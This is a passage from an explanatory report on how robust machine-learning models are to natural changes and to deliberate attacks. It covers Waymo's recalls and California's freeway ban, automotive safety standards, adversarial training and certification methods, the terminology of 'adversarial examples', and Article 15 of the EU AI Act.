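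well below the permitted $2\times10^{-4}$ per taxi operation. But fog or glare that hides the sign in one picture will probably hide it in the next. If the misses always came together, the system would fail to warn the pilot in 10% of cases, 500 times the limit, and the network would still meet its 10% requirement. Pai accepts that the pictures aren't independent and wants testers to use realistic sequences of them. By the $3/n$ rule, that means about 15,000 sequences without a failure.

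Treating failures as faults in the requirements works well if the developer can name the missing condition, as in one of Waymo's 2026 recalls. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, the cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road. A test of the sensors would have missed this, because the sensors detected the water and the car then made the wrong decision. NHTSA noted in its reply that Waymo updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a permanent remedy. These changes narrowed the operating domain to exclude most situations in which the failure could occur.

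Limiting the conditions in which a car drives itself helps only if the car stays within them. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Investigators asked whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond properly. A driver must supervise the system at all times, but this is a weak safeguard if glare blinds both the camera and the driver.

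### Two standards, divided by intent

The car industry has separate standards for accidents and attacks. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even when every part works as intended. Engineers who follow it look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun or an unusual load on a lorry, that make the car behave dangerously. They also consider mistakes that drivers can be expected to make. They sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to make both the known and unknown hazardous groups small enough. A third standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts.

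ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers cybersecurity. Engineers list what an attacker might want to damage or steal, work out the possible routes of attack, and rate each route by its feasibility and the harm it could do. Feasibility can depend on the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge the attack requires.

| | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | Limits of the design, surroundings, foreseeable misuse | An attacker |
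| Example | Low sun dazzles a camera | Somebody aims a laser at a camera |
| What makes a case urgent | Serious harm in conditions that traffic will plausibly produce | Serious harm by a route that an attacker could plausibly use |

It makes sense to judge the urgency of natural failures and attacks differently. The sun dazzles a camera only when the road points towards it, so the frequency of this failure matters. An attacker can choose the moment, so it doesn't matter how rarely the bad angle occurs naturally. Adaptive stress testing therefore suits natural failures well, while an unweighted search suits attacks, provided it covers only changes that an attacker could make.

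Neither standard justifies testing only one way. The sun and a laser may produce nearly the same image in the camera, so a developer can search once for the most damaging patterns of glare and give the results to both teams. One team can then estimate how often the sun produces each pattern, and the other can estimate how hard it would be to produce with a laser. Intent also doesn't always show which team should handle a problem. If a thief takes half the cones from a roadworks site to sell them, the theft is deliberate, but the thief isn't trying to affect driverless cars, so the missing cones are an unintended change. European Union law also divides robustness partly by intent.

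### Waymo's record on streets and freeways

On city streets, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The company counts crashes regardless of fault and adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also corrects the human rate of injury crashes for unreported crashes, but doesn't do so for the rate of serious ones. Waymo estimates that its cars prevented 841 crashes. Assuming each would have injured at least one person, it concluded in a September 2026 post that at least 841 people had avoided injury.

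Independent evidence supports this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports lower rates than for human drivers, by 81% for injury crashes and by 68% for all crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. The researchers had to judge which crashes those were, and they counted only 64. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Both comparisons use average drivers, some of whom are drunk or drowsy, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

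Scoring by the worst group instead of the average doesn't change the conclusion. Among Waymo's five areas, the smallest reduction in injury crashes was 65%, in Los Angeles. Among the crash types for which Waymo found a significant difference, the smallest reduction was 48%, for rear-end crashes. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it says it has driven too few miles on them, so these results could not reveal a problem there.

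According to a report to NHTSA cited by The Washington Times (2026), Waymo's cars in the Phoenix area drove past signs about closed ramps and into freeway construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a freeway lane closure. Waymo stopped its freeway service that month and recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company attributes the incidents to the cars putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

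Pai's view fits the first cause better than the second. A car that drives into a closure to avoid a merging lorry may be following a badly chosen priority, which is a fault in the requirements. But Waymo surely expected its cars to recognise construction zones, so if a car didn't recognise one, the requirement was probably adequate and the model failed to meet it.

Waymo resumed freeway rides on July 29, according to Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). On November 5, three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Around the same time, another car appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, restricted Waymo's permit from November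 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV as saying that the freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. The DMV added that this had happened after the restrictions and repairs that followed the May incidents.

Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The order applies only to California, but Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). This was the second halt of 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

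The company's reply is relevant but doesn't settle much. The cars entered construction zones at least 16 times on four days. Even if each entry had a 10% chance of hitting a worker, there would be a 19% chance that nobody was hit in 16 entries. The entries also came in clusters, as one would expect from cars running copies of the same software. A statistic that counts only injuries leaves out all of these entries unless somebody is hurt.

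The DMV's freeway ban seems a reasonable response to both the failure and Waymo's good record in cities. The DMV had evidence that a specific failure had come back after a repair, and it removed only the part of the operating domain where that failure occurs. City rides, which produced the good record, can continue. The ban will still cause more injuries than it prevents if people who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway drive themselves instead, and if Waymo's cars are as much safer there as they are on city streets. Nobody outside the company can check whether they are, because it has published no comparison for freeways.

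The order will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Random trials alone would be slow, since Waymo would need to test about 3,000 varied closures without an entry to show that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000. If the cars give too much weight to other hazards, many of those trials also could not reveal the failure, because it appears only when a closure and another hazard coincide. A search that varies the cones, signs and merging traffic together should find such combinations much sooner.

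## Training and certifying models against worst-case changes

*Adversarial training* searches throughout training for the most damaging version of each example and trains the model on what it finds. *Certification* means proving that no change in a given set alters a prediction. Researchers developed both mainly to stop attacks that make small pixel changes, and the evidence is mixed on whether they help with unintended changes such as fog, new scanners or reworded questions.

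### Adversarial training step by step

Ordinary training looks for the adjustable numbers $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss. Adversarial training puts a maximum inside the average:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

For images, the program usually works like this:

1. It takes a small batch of labelled images.
2. For each image, it runs projected gradient descent (PGD) for $K$ steps to find a change that raises the loss as much as possible.
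3. It computes the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. It adjusts $\theta$ to lower that loss, then moves on to the next batch.

The program has to search again every time it returns to an image, because the model has been updated and the damaging change found earlier may now be harmless. Each search step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. In *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Gulshad and Smeulders (2021) therefore estimate that training with $K$ search steps takes $K$ times as much computation as ordinary training. They used ten steps. Large models also need a lot of memory. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) presents a method that reduces the memory needed to adapt a large pretrained image model. On three of five benchmarks of image corruptions and newly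 collected photographs, models adapted this way lost a smaller share of their accuracy than models given full adversarial training.

### Training that tolerates a few failures

Robey and colleagues replaced the maximum with a milder quantity, because they thought that adversarial training sacrifices too much accuracy to guard against very rare changes. For each image, their method minimises

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\{\alpha+\frac{1}{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\max\big(0,\ \ell(h_\theta(x+\delta),y)-\alpha\big)\big]\Big\},$$

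which equals the average loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of random changes. Financial analysts call it the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). The program proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a number of random changes for each image and computes their losses.
2. It adjusts a threshold $\alpha$ for the image, upwards if more than a fraction $\rho$ of the losses exceed it and downwards if fewer do. It repeats this several times with new random changes.
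3. It adjusts the model to lower the losses above the threshold and ignores the rest.

At $\rho=1$ this is ordinary training on noisy images, and as $\rho$ approaches zero it approaches worst-case training. The method is stricter than the score it is meant to improve. In the earlier example, an input has a loss of 10 under 1% of changes and 0.1 under the others. A tolerance of 5% gives a score of 0.1 but a training objective of 2.08, because the objective includes the large losses in its average. Minimising the score directly would not require fixing those failures.

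In theory, tolerating even a tiny share of failures can greatly reduce the error added by making a model robust. Robey and colleagues analysed a linear classifier for two classes of normally distributed data with $d$ features. Requiring correct answers under every change of a fixed length adds error that doesn't shrink as $d$ grows. If the classifier only has to be correct under 99% of those changes, the added error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, because random changes rarely point towards the decision boundary.

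Their experiments on CIFAR-10 supported this. The new method correctly classified 93.8% of unaltered images, compared with 94.4% for ordinary training and 84.4% for adversarial training. For 88.6% of images, it was correct under at least 99% of random changes, compared with 79.2% of images for ordinary training and 82.3% for adversarial training. Its accuracy was only 0.7% against a worst-case search, so it offers almost no protection from attackers.

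### A benchmark for random changes

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models, seven image datasets and ten network designs. It concluded that adversarial training usually handles random changes better than methods designed for them, and suggested that there may be little practical need for those methods.

That conclusion depends on which images they counted. Their scores for random changes cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, which favours networks that get many unaltered images wrong. They chose this deliberately, and they criticise Robey and colleagues' code for including misclassified images, arguing that a network shouldn't get credit for being consistently wrong. But Robey and colleagues' formula requires the prediction to match the correct label, so a consistently wrong prediction already counts as a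 failure.

Multiplying each score by the network's accuracy on unaltered images approximates its accuracy on all images. This estimate is slightly too low because noise occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one. The table shows these estimates for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Small noise changes each pixel by up to about 8 of 255 steps, roughly the limit used in training, and large noise by up to about 31. The "worst change" column shows accuracy under AutoAttack.

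| Training | Unaltered | Small noise | Large noise | Worst change | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 92.6% | 44.6% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 66.4% | 0.0% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 88.7% | 61.4% | 0.0% | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 46.3% | 30 |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.6% | 87.2% | 82.9% | 44.8% | 27 |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.4% | 86.1% | 82.4% | 44.0% | 160 |

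KL-PGD searches for the change that most alters the network's output probabilities, instead of the one that most raises the loss. AT-PR runs several searches for damaging changes and trains on the one with the largest region of errors around it.

Zhang and colleagues' claim that adversarial training improves robustness to random changes "for free" does not hold over all images, because under small noise the PGD network is nine points less accurate than the ordinary one. Under large noise, it is much more accurate than both the ordinary network and the one trained on uniform noise. However, a network trained on *Gaussian* noise matched PGD under the same large noise, with about 79.6% accuracy, and still classified 93.3% of unaltered images correctly. A developer who expects only pixel noise should probably try Gaussian-noise training first. By the break-even formula, switching from uniform-noise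 training to KL-PGD is worthwhile only if something close to the worst change occurs in more than about 13% of images.

The CVaR method also did poorly in the benchmark. Robey and colleagues described it as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training, but here it took twice as long as PGD because it needs many random changes per image. It was also less accurate than simple noise training on every measure except worst-case accuracy, where both scored zero. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Robey and colleagues, however, noise training handled random changes about as well as ordinary training and clearly worse than the CVaR method, so the ranking seems to depend on details of the set-up. The CVaR network's results also show why testing with a single search is risky. The network classified 33% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD search and none under a different 20-step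 search.

Adversarial training has another drawback that the table doesn't show, which is that worst-case performance generalises badly from a limited dataset. The PGD network's accuracy under a worst-case search was 25 percentage points higher on its training images than on test images. Poor generalisation could be a serious problem for a hospital with a few hundred labelled scans.

### Occlusion, blur and bent images

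All the noise in that benchmark changes pixels independently. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) tested more realistic changes in 320 experiments on five image datasets. They used elastic deformation, a large dot covering part of the image, Gaussian noise, a wavy distortion, changes in colour saturation and blur. To compare them fairly, they set the strength of every kind of change, including those found by search, so that each lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by ten percentage points.

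Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the realistic changes, in some cases doubling the original ten-point loss. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images in four of the five datasets. Training on elastic deformation, waves or occlusion mostly preserved accuracy on unaltered images and improved it on most changes that were absent from training.

Gulshad and colleagues also found that training on realistic changes helped against changes found by search. This is weak evidence that such training protects against attackers, because they limited the search to changes that lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by only ten points, and an unrestricted search usually lowers it to almost zero. The 2021 follow-up shows how small the changes from the limited search were. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise needed a mean squared change several hundred times as large to lower accuracy by the same amount.

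These results fit the corrected *PRBench* figures quite well. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to pixel noise, but it lowers accuracy in general and does not prepare the network for a dot that covers a bird's head.

### Why misleading features become more attractive

Adversarial training can do more harm than its lower accuracy on ordinary images would suggest. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explained this with a linear model that predicts a number $y$ as $\langle\theta,x\rangle$, the weighted sum of the features in $x$. If a search may change the features by a total of $\epsilon$, measured by the $p$-norm, the largest squared error it can cause is

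$$\big(|y-\langle\theta,x\rangle|+\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

Adversarial training therefore penalises large weights, and a model can often reduce this penalty by using more features, including misleading ones.

Suppose the classifier that recognises cows partly by grass has two features, the animal's shape and the background. In the training photographs, both are $+1$ for cows and $-1$ for other animals. One model puts a weight of 1 on shape and 0 on background, and another puts 0.5 on each. Both predict the training labels perfectly. If the search is limited by straight-line distance ($p=2$), it can change the first model's output by $\epsilon$ but the second's by only $0.71\epsilon$, because it has to split the change between two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the second model. When a cow stands on a beach, its shape is $+1$ and the background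 is $-1$. The first model's output is still 1, but the second's is 0, which doesn't indicate either class.

If the search can instead change every feature by up to $\epsilon$ ($p=\infty$), it moves both models' outputs by $\epsilon$, so mixing the features doesn't help. But if the background feature has a larger scale, say $+3$ and $-3$, a model can predict the training labels from the background alone with a weight of $1/3$. The search then moves that model's output by only $\epsilon/3$. Adversarial training therefore favors this model most, even though it classifies the cow on the beach as "not a cow" with full confidence.

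Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks. On common corruptions such as noise and blur, which damage both the object and the background, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to accuracy on unaltered images. On ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed in unusual positions and places, it fell by more than that. When they pasted objects onto backgrounds from other classes instead of the same class, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy and an adversarially trained one lost 18.9%. Networks trained against changes limited by straight-line distance showed the effect more consistently than those trained against a limit on each pixel, as the theory predicts.

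Adversarial training does not always reduce robustness to distribution shift. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* also finds conditions in which adversarial perturbations improve it, and *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit for sound recordings. The risk is greatest when the training data contain a clue that will stop working in use, such as the hospital marks that predicted pneumonia.

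Developers can keep the worst-case method but change the perturbation set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* does this for natural variation such as snow. It trains the model on images altered by a learned generator, similar to the one Wong and Kolter used to define perturbation sets. It searches for the worst case among the generator's few settings instead of over all the pixels. Training this way can't make the model robust to kinds of variation the generator never learned.

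### Certifying a prediction

Even if a developer's search finds no errors, a better search may still find one. A certificate rules this out for a given input and a given set of changes. *Exact* methods determine whether any damaging change exists, but in 2019 they couldn't handle networks with more than about 100,000 internal units. *Conservative* methods only estimate an outer limit on what each layer of the network can produce, which makes them faster but means they may fail to certify a stable prediction.

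Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, took a different approach that works for networks of any size. *Randomised smoothing* turns an ordinary classifier into a new one that takes a vote among noisy copies of the input:

1. The developer trains a base classifier on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. To classify an image, the program adds fresh noise to many copies, runs the base classifier on each, and picks the most common label.
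3. It counts the votes for this label on a second set of noisy copies and computes a lower confidence limit $p$ for the label's true share.
4. If $p$ is above one half, the program certifies that the vote's winner stays the same for every change shorter than $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise it gives no answer.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, $\sigma=0.5$, and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the label "panda". *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) reports that Cohen and colleagues used this number of copies and accepted a 0.1% risk of a false certificate. At that risk, the lower limit is $p=0.989$. The normal quantile is 2.29, so the certified radius is about 1.14. A unanimous vote would give $p=0.99993$ and a radius of 1.9, the largest that can be certified with 100,000 copies at this noise level.

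The proof asks how many votes a change $\delta$ could possibly take away. Adding $\delta$ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Among all base classifiers that gave "panda" at least a share $p$ of the votes, the one that loses most has a flat decision boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Even then, the share of "panda" votes after the shift is

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big),$$

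which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In the example, a change of length 1 leaves at least 61% of the votes. This is the formula that Ford and colleagues tested as an approximation for ordinary networks. For the smoothed classifier it is a theorem, whatever the base classifier looks like.

A certified prediction is guaranteed to be stable but can still be wrong, so researchers report the share of images whose predictions are both correct and certified. For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report 49% at a radius of 0.5, with noise level $\sigma=0.25$, and 12% at a radius of 3, with $\sigma=1$. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image, so accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% at $\sigma=0.25$ to 57% at $\sigma=0.5$ and 44% at $\sigma=1$. Each certificate takes 100,000 runs of the network, which is too slow for a car that has to react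 within a fraction of a second.

### Fog is outside the ball

The certified set is a ball around the image, and its radius is tiny compared with most realistic changes. Brightening all 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 image by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, is a change of length 1.52, already outside the certified radius of 1.14. A light fog that moves each value by 20 steps is a change of length 30. To certify a radius of 30 with 100,000 copies, the developer would need noise with a standard deviation of about 8, which is eight times the range from black to white and would leave nothing of the image.

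The smoothed classifier may still recognise the panda in fog, but the vote shares don't guarantee it. Cohen and colleagues show that the vote shares alone can't be used to certify any larger set of changes, because for any change longer than $R$, some base classifier with the same votes has a smoothed version whose prediction would differ.

A new scanner usually poses the same problem as fog because it alters nearly every pixel in a coordinated way. For a reworded question, it isn't clear what the radius would mean, because replacing "tummy" with "abdomen" is not a small numerical change. A program can add noise to the numbers that a language model uses to represent the question, but someone would still have to show that the rewording falls within the radius.

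### Certificates for realistic changes

If a simple formula describes a change, such as rotation, a certificate can cover a range of the formula's settings. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) addresses changes of perspective, such as a camera seeing a flat sign from another angle. For changes without a formula, such as weather or facial features, some researchers have certified predictions over the settings of an image generator, which needs a lot of training data for each kind of change.

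Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, avoid this by describing the change in words. The models they study turn images and captions into lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, and give an image the label whose caption has the most similar embedding. The method takes two captions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", and rotates the image's embedding from the first towards the second. Each label's similarity follows a simple wave along this path, so the method can calculate exactly where one label overtakes another. In their example, the prediction remains "gyoza" for the first 77% of the path and then becomes "samosa".

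This result is exact for embeddings, but it applies to photographs only if the embedding of a truly triangular gyoza lies on that path. Yang and colleagues found that the predicted changes matched those on generated and real images, which is encouraging but not proof. A changed label also isn't always an error. For a "soft" photo, the label switched to "dumplings", which is still correct because gyoza are dumplings.

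*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) adapts randomised smoothing to the variation found in the data. For each image, the method finds the 500 most similar training images and measures the directions in which they differ. It then adds noise mainly in those directions, so the certified set is an ellipsoid instead of a ball. On celebrity portraits, the noise changes smiles, skin tone and hair instead of covering the face with specks. At $\sigma=0.5$, a smile classifier was correct and certified on 92% of 100 test images, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing.

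The comparison exaggerates the improvement. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge that the same $\sigma$ produces changes of different sizes in the two methods, although their further tests suggest that the choice of directions also matters. Ordinary smoothing also depends on retraining the classifier on noisy images, which they didn't do, and the classifier ended up predicting "no smile" every time.

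The guarantee covers only changes within the ellipsoid, which extends in at most 500 directions, far fewer than the number of pixel values. If no training image contains fog, fog won't be among those directions. A change with any component outside them isn't covered, and a second photograph of the same person would almost certainly differ from the first in other directions too, if only because of sensor noise. The proof also assumes the noise stays as it was set for the original image. If the program received the second photograph as a new input, it would find different neighbours and use different noise, and the certificate doesn't cover the resulting vote.

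Most robustness certificates for medical models so far cover only bounded adversarial perturbations. For example, *CalCErt* (2026) certifies whether a medical image classifier's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but only under such perturbations.

For vehicles, a proof about the whole system can be more useful than one about each image. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) studies an aircraft that taxis using a camera and a neural network, and defines failure as straying too far from the runway's centreline. Exact proofs work only for networks of modest size, and there is no precise model of how a real camera behaves in bad light. The paper therefore calculates probabilities for a sequence of scenarios, such as bright and dark conditions, in which the network performs very differently. An occasional misread image is acceptable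 here if the aircraft can correct its course in time. The accuracy of the result depends on the estimates of how the network performs in each kind of light, which require images collected in those conditions, including the dark.

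## What to call changes nobody intended, in research and in law

In machine learning research, "adversarial" can mean that an attacker changed an input, or only that somebody searched for the most damaging change. Researchers use the word in the second sense when they call a training method "adversarial" even though it prepares a model for natural changes such as snow. A hospital that confuses the two meanings may skip a test it needs because it expects no attackers. The choice of words now also matters legally, because the European Union's AI Act sets separate requirements for accidents and attacks.

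### How "adversarial example" acquired an attacker

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the term while helping to write a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. The paper was about how neural networks generalise, and no attacker figured in it. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change $\delta$ that made the network $h$ give that label:

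$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x+\delta)=l.$$

They solved this approximately by following the network's gradients, and the changes they found were usually too small to see. It puzzled them that a network could do so well on test images when such small changes made it fail. They suggested that the images causing these errors are so improbable that a random test set hardly ever contains one.

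Battista Biggio and colleagues had published a similar method earlier the same year. They worked in computer security and studied what they called evasion, in which an attacker alters a malicious file until a detector lets it through. The term that later spread, "adversarial example", came from the other group, which wasn't studying attackers.

In 2014, Goodfellow and two co-authors described adversarial examples as the result of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". That definition is about how damaging the change is. A 2017 OpenAI blog post that Goodfellow co-wrote added an attacker to the definition, describing adversarial examples as inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer and colleagues adopted this wording a year later and explained that it requires an adversary to have supplied the input, but doesn't require the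 input itself to be special in any way.

Goodfellow concedes that researchers have no agreed definition of an adversarial example, and defends the 2017 definition on three points. The first is that an adversarial example needn't be a slightly changed version of another input. Researchers limited the size of changes mainly to save labour. They need the correct label to score a model on a new image, and the easiest way to get it is to copy the label of a nearby image. The limit should therefore be as large as possible without changing the image's correct class.

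Goodfellow illustrates the problem with handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. One image of a 4 and one of a 9 are 2.83 apart in straight-line distance, while random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a digit by 4.8. A limit on straight-line distance that allows the noise would therefore also allow the 4 to become the 9. Limiting how much any single pixel can change avoids this, because any two images of different digits (leaving out the 1s) differ by at least 0.76 in some pixel.

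Goodfellow's second point is that a mistake is a departure from the right answer, not from what people perceive. People fall for optical illusions, and a good system should be harder to fool. The third point is that an input can be an adversarial example even if the attack fails. If only successful inputs counted as adversarial examples, every model would have an error rate of 100% on them, and nobody could compare two defences by that measure.

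These are good reasons to drop the size limit, the appeal to human perception and the requirement of success, but not to require an attacker. A developer who searches for the most damaging kind of glare can also accept large changes, score the model against the right answer and count the attempts that fail.

### The apple in the mesh bag

Goodfellow's own borderline case is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag. A leading vision model of the time tagged it only as "material". Goodfellow's family could tell it was fruit, and their best guess was an apple. When Goodfellow blurred the picture, the model tagged it "still life photography", so it could handle pictures of this general kind and the mesh had caused the error.

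The lecture first uses the photograph to illustrate how "natural but unusual data" can fool a model, since people with phones take odd pictures. It later counts the photograph as an adversarial example, because Goodfellow had deliberately looked for a strange setting that would fool the model. If a shopper had taken the same picture to find out what was in the bag, it would have been only natural data. A developer who receives the file in an error report can't tell which it is without knowing why somebody took it.

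Goodfellow wanted the model to fail, but that doesn't make the photograph a clear case of attack, because testers also want a model to fail so that they can show or repair a weakness. The photograph is better described as the result of a worst-case search done by hand, using a fruit bag rather than gradients.

Defining adversarial examples by their origin also makes some arguments true by wording alone. Petersen and colleagues argued that adversarial examples are no concern inside a hospital, because only authorised staff can reach the model. This follows almost directly from the 2017 definition but not from the 2013 one, because a small change that alters a diagnosis exists whether or not anyone is there to make it. How often scanners and patients produce similar changes is an open question that no definition can answer.

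### Names for everything else

Researchers have at least six names for changes that are not attacks. Two recent works use "non-adversarial". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) is a legal analysis, and *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) is a study of what auditors should check. The older names come mostly from research on images.

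| Name | Some who use it | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Tocchetti and colleagues; *Lost in Vagueness* | Noise, weather and other changes that arise by themselves in use |
| Non-adversarial | Nolte and colleagues; Owotogbe and colleagues; Faghih and colleagues | Blur, worn sensors, new populations, rewordings |
| Real-world | Scher and Trügler | Changes that an expert expects in one particular application |
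| Corruption | Hendrycks and Dietterich | Fifteen kinds of image damage at five strengths |
| Distribution shift | *Lost in Vagueness*, as another name for "natural" | Any gap between the training data and the data in use |
| Natural adversarial example | Hendrycks and other colleagues | Unaltered photographs that a classifier got wrong |

The word "natural" suits a change caused by fog but not one caused by a software update. Nolte and colleagues give an X-ray machine upgrade as an example of a natural shift, although engineers designed the upgrade and a hospital chose to install it. The word also has a nearly opposite use in papers on adversarial training, where "natural accuracy" usually means accuracy on unaltered images.

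"Non-adversarial" avoids that confusion, but Owotogbe and colleagues define it through "naturally occurring changes", which brings back the first problem. A supplier's routine update is not meant to cause failure, but it does not occur naturally either. The gap appeared in their own survey, where two respondents pointed out that systems depend on outside models, data and services. The researchers then added a requirement to assess how a failure or change in these could affect the system.

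The larger problem with "non-adversarial" is that readers take it to mean "average case". The term is meant to say that no attacker caused the change, but "adversarial" can also describe a search for the worst case, so "non-adversarial" seems to rule out that search. Faghih and colleagues called their rewordings non-adversarial but still scored each question by its worst wording, and a reader expecting an average could easily miss this. In biology, readers could make the opposite mistake. Masters and colleagues called their physics-based tests of drug binding adversarial because the tests were deliberately hard, though there was no attacker and no search.

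"Corruption" implies damage, but many harmful changes do not damage the input. An upgraded scanner may produce sharper images and still confuse a model that learned from blurred ones. An ordinary photograph of a cow on a beach may confuse a model that learned from cows on grass. "Real-world" fairly describes the changes that Scher and Trügler had in mind, but it also covers changes made by attackers, such as people who film a television screen to stream a boxing match.

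"Distribution shift" is a precise term for a change in how often each kind of input occurs, whereas a perturbation changes a single input. Goodfellow describes an attacker as someone who deliberately shifts the distribution towards unusual inputs, so the term doesn't separate accidents from attacks. Accidental failures can also happen without a shift. For example, a model might always fail on foggy images even though they make up 1% of the images both in training and in use.

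In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and other colleagues gave the name "natural adversarial examples" to a set of ordinary photographs. They gathered many pictures and kept those that a particular network, a ResNet-50, misclassified. The name contradicts itself under the 2017 definition, because no attacker designed the pictures. But selecting the failures from a large collection is a kind of worst-case search, limited to existing pictures. The ResNet-50's accuracy on the set is zero by construction, which is the situation Goodfellow wanted to avoid. Other networks' scores are informative, but they don't measure how often those networks misclassify everyday photographs.

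### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (European Commission, *Article 15*). Article 15(4) requires them to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may arise in the system or its surroundings, particularly when the system interacts with people or other systems.

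Article 15(5) requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The threats it covers include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. It calls such inputs "adversarial examples", the term used by Szegedy's group, or "model evasion", the term used by Biggio's group, and it uses both terms for attacks.

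Nolte and colleagues map Article 15(4) to what machine learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, and Article 15(5) to adversarial robustness. This mapping fits the text well and helps engineers find the research relevant to each duty. It fits least well for distribution shift. An upgraded X-ray machine that works as designed has no error or fault, but the resulting change in the data could count as an "inconsistency" if that word covers a mismatch between the data in training and the data in use. Recital 75, part of the Act's introductory explanation, supports this broad reading because it lists "unexpected situations" alongside errors, faults and inconsistencies. Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties.

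Other legal texts group accidents and attacks together. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines a cyber threat as any potential "circumstance, event or action" that could harm a network, an information system or its users, which covers a flood in a server room as well as a break-in. Recital 27 of the AI Act puts both causes under robustness instead. It describes "technical robustness and safety" as both robustness when problems occur and resilience against attempts to alter a system for unlawful use. The recital restates ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019, before the Act separated robustness from cybersecurity, and Nolte and colleagues treat its wording as a remnant of them.

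| Text | Name for protection against accidents | Name for protection against attacks |
|---|---|---|
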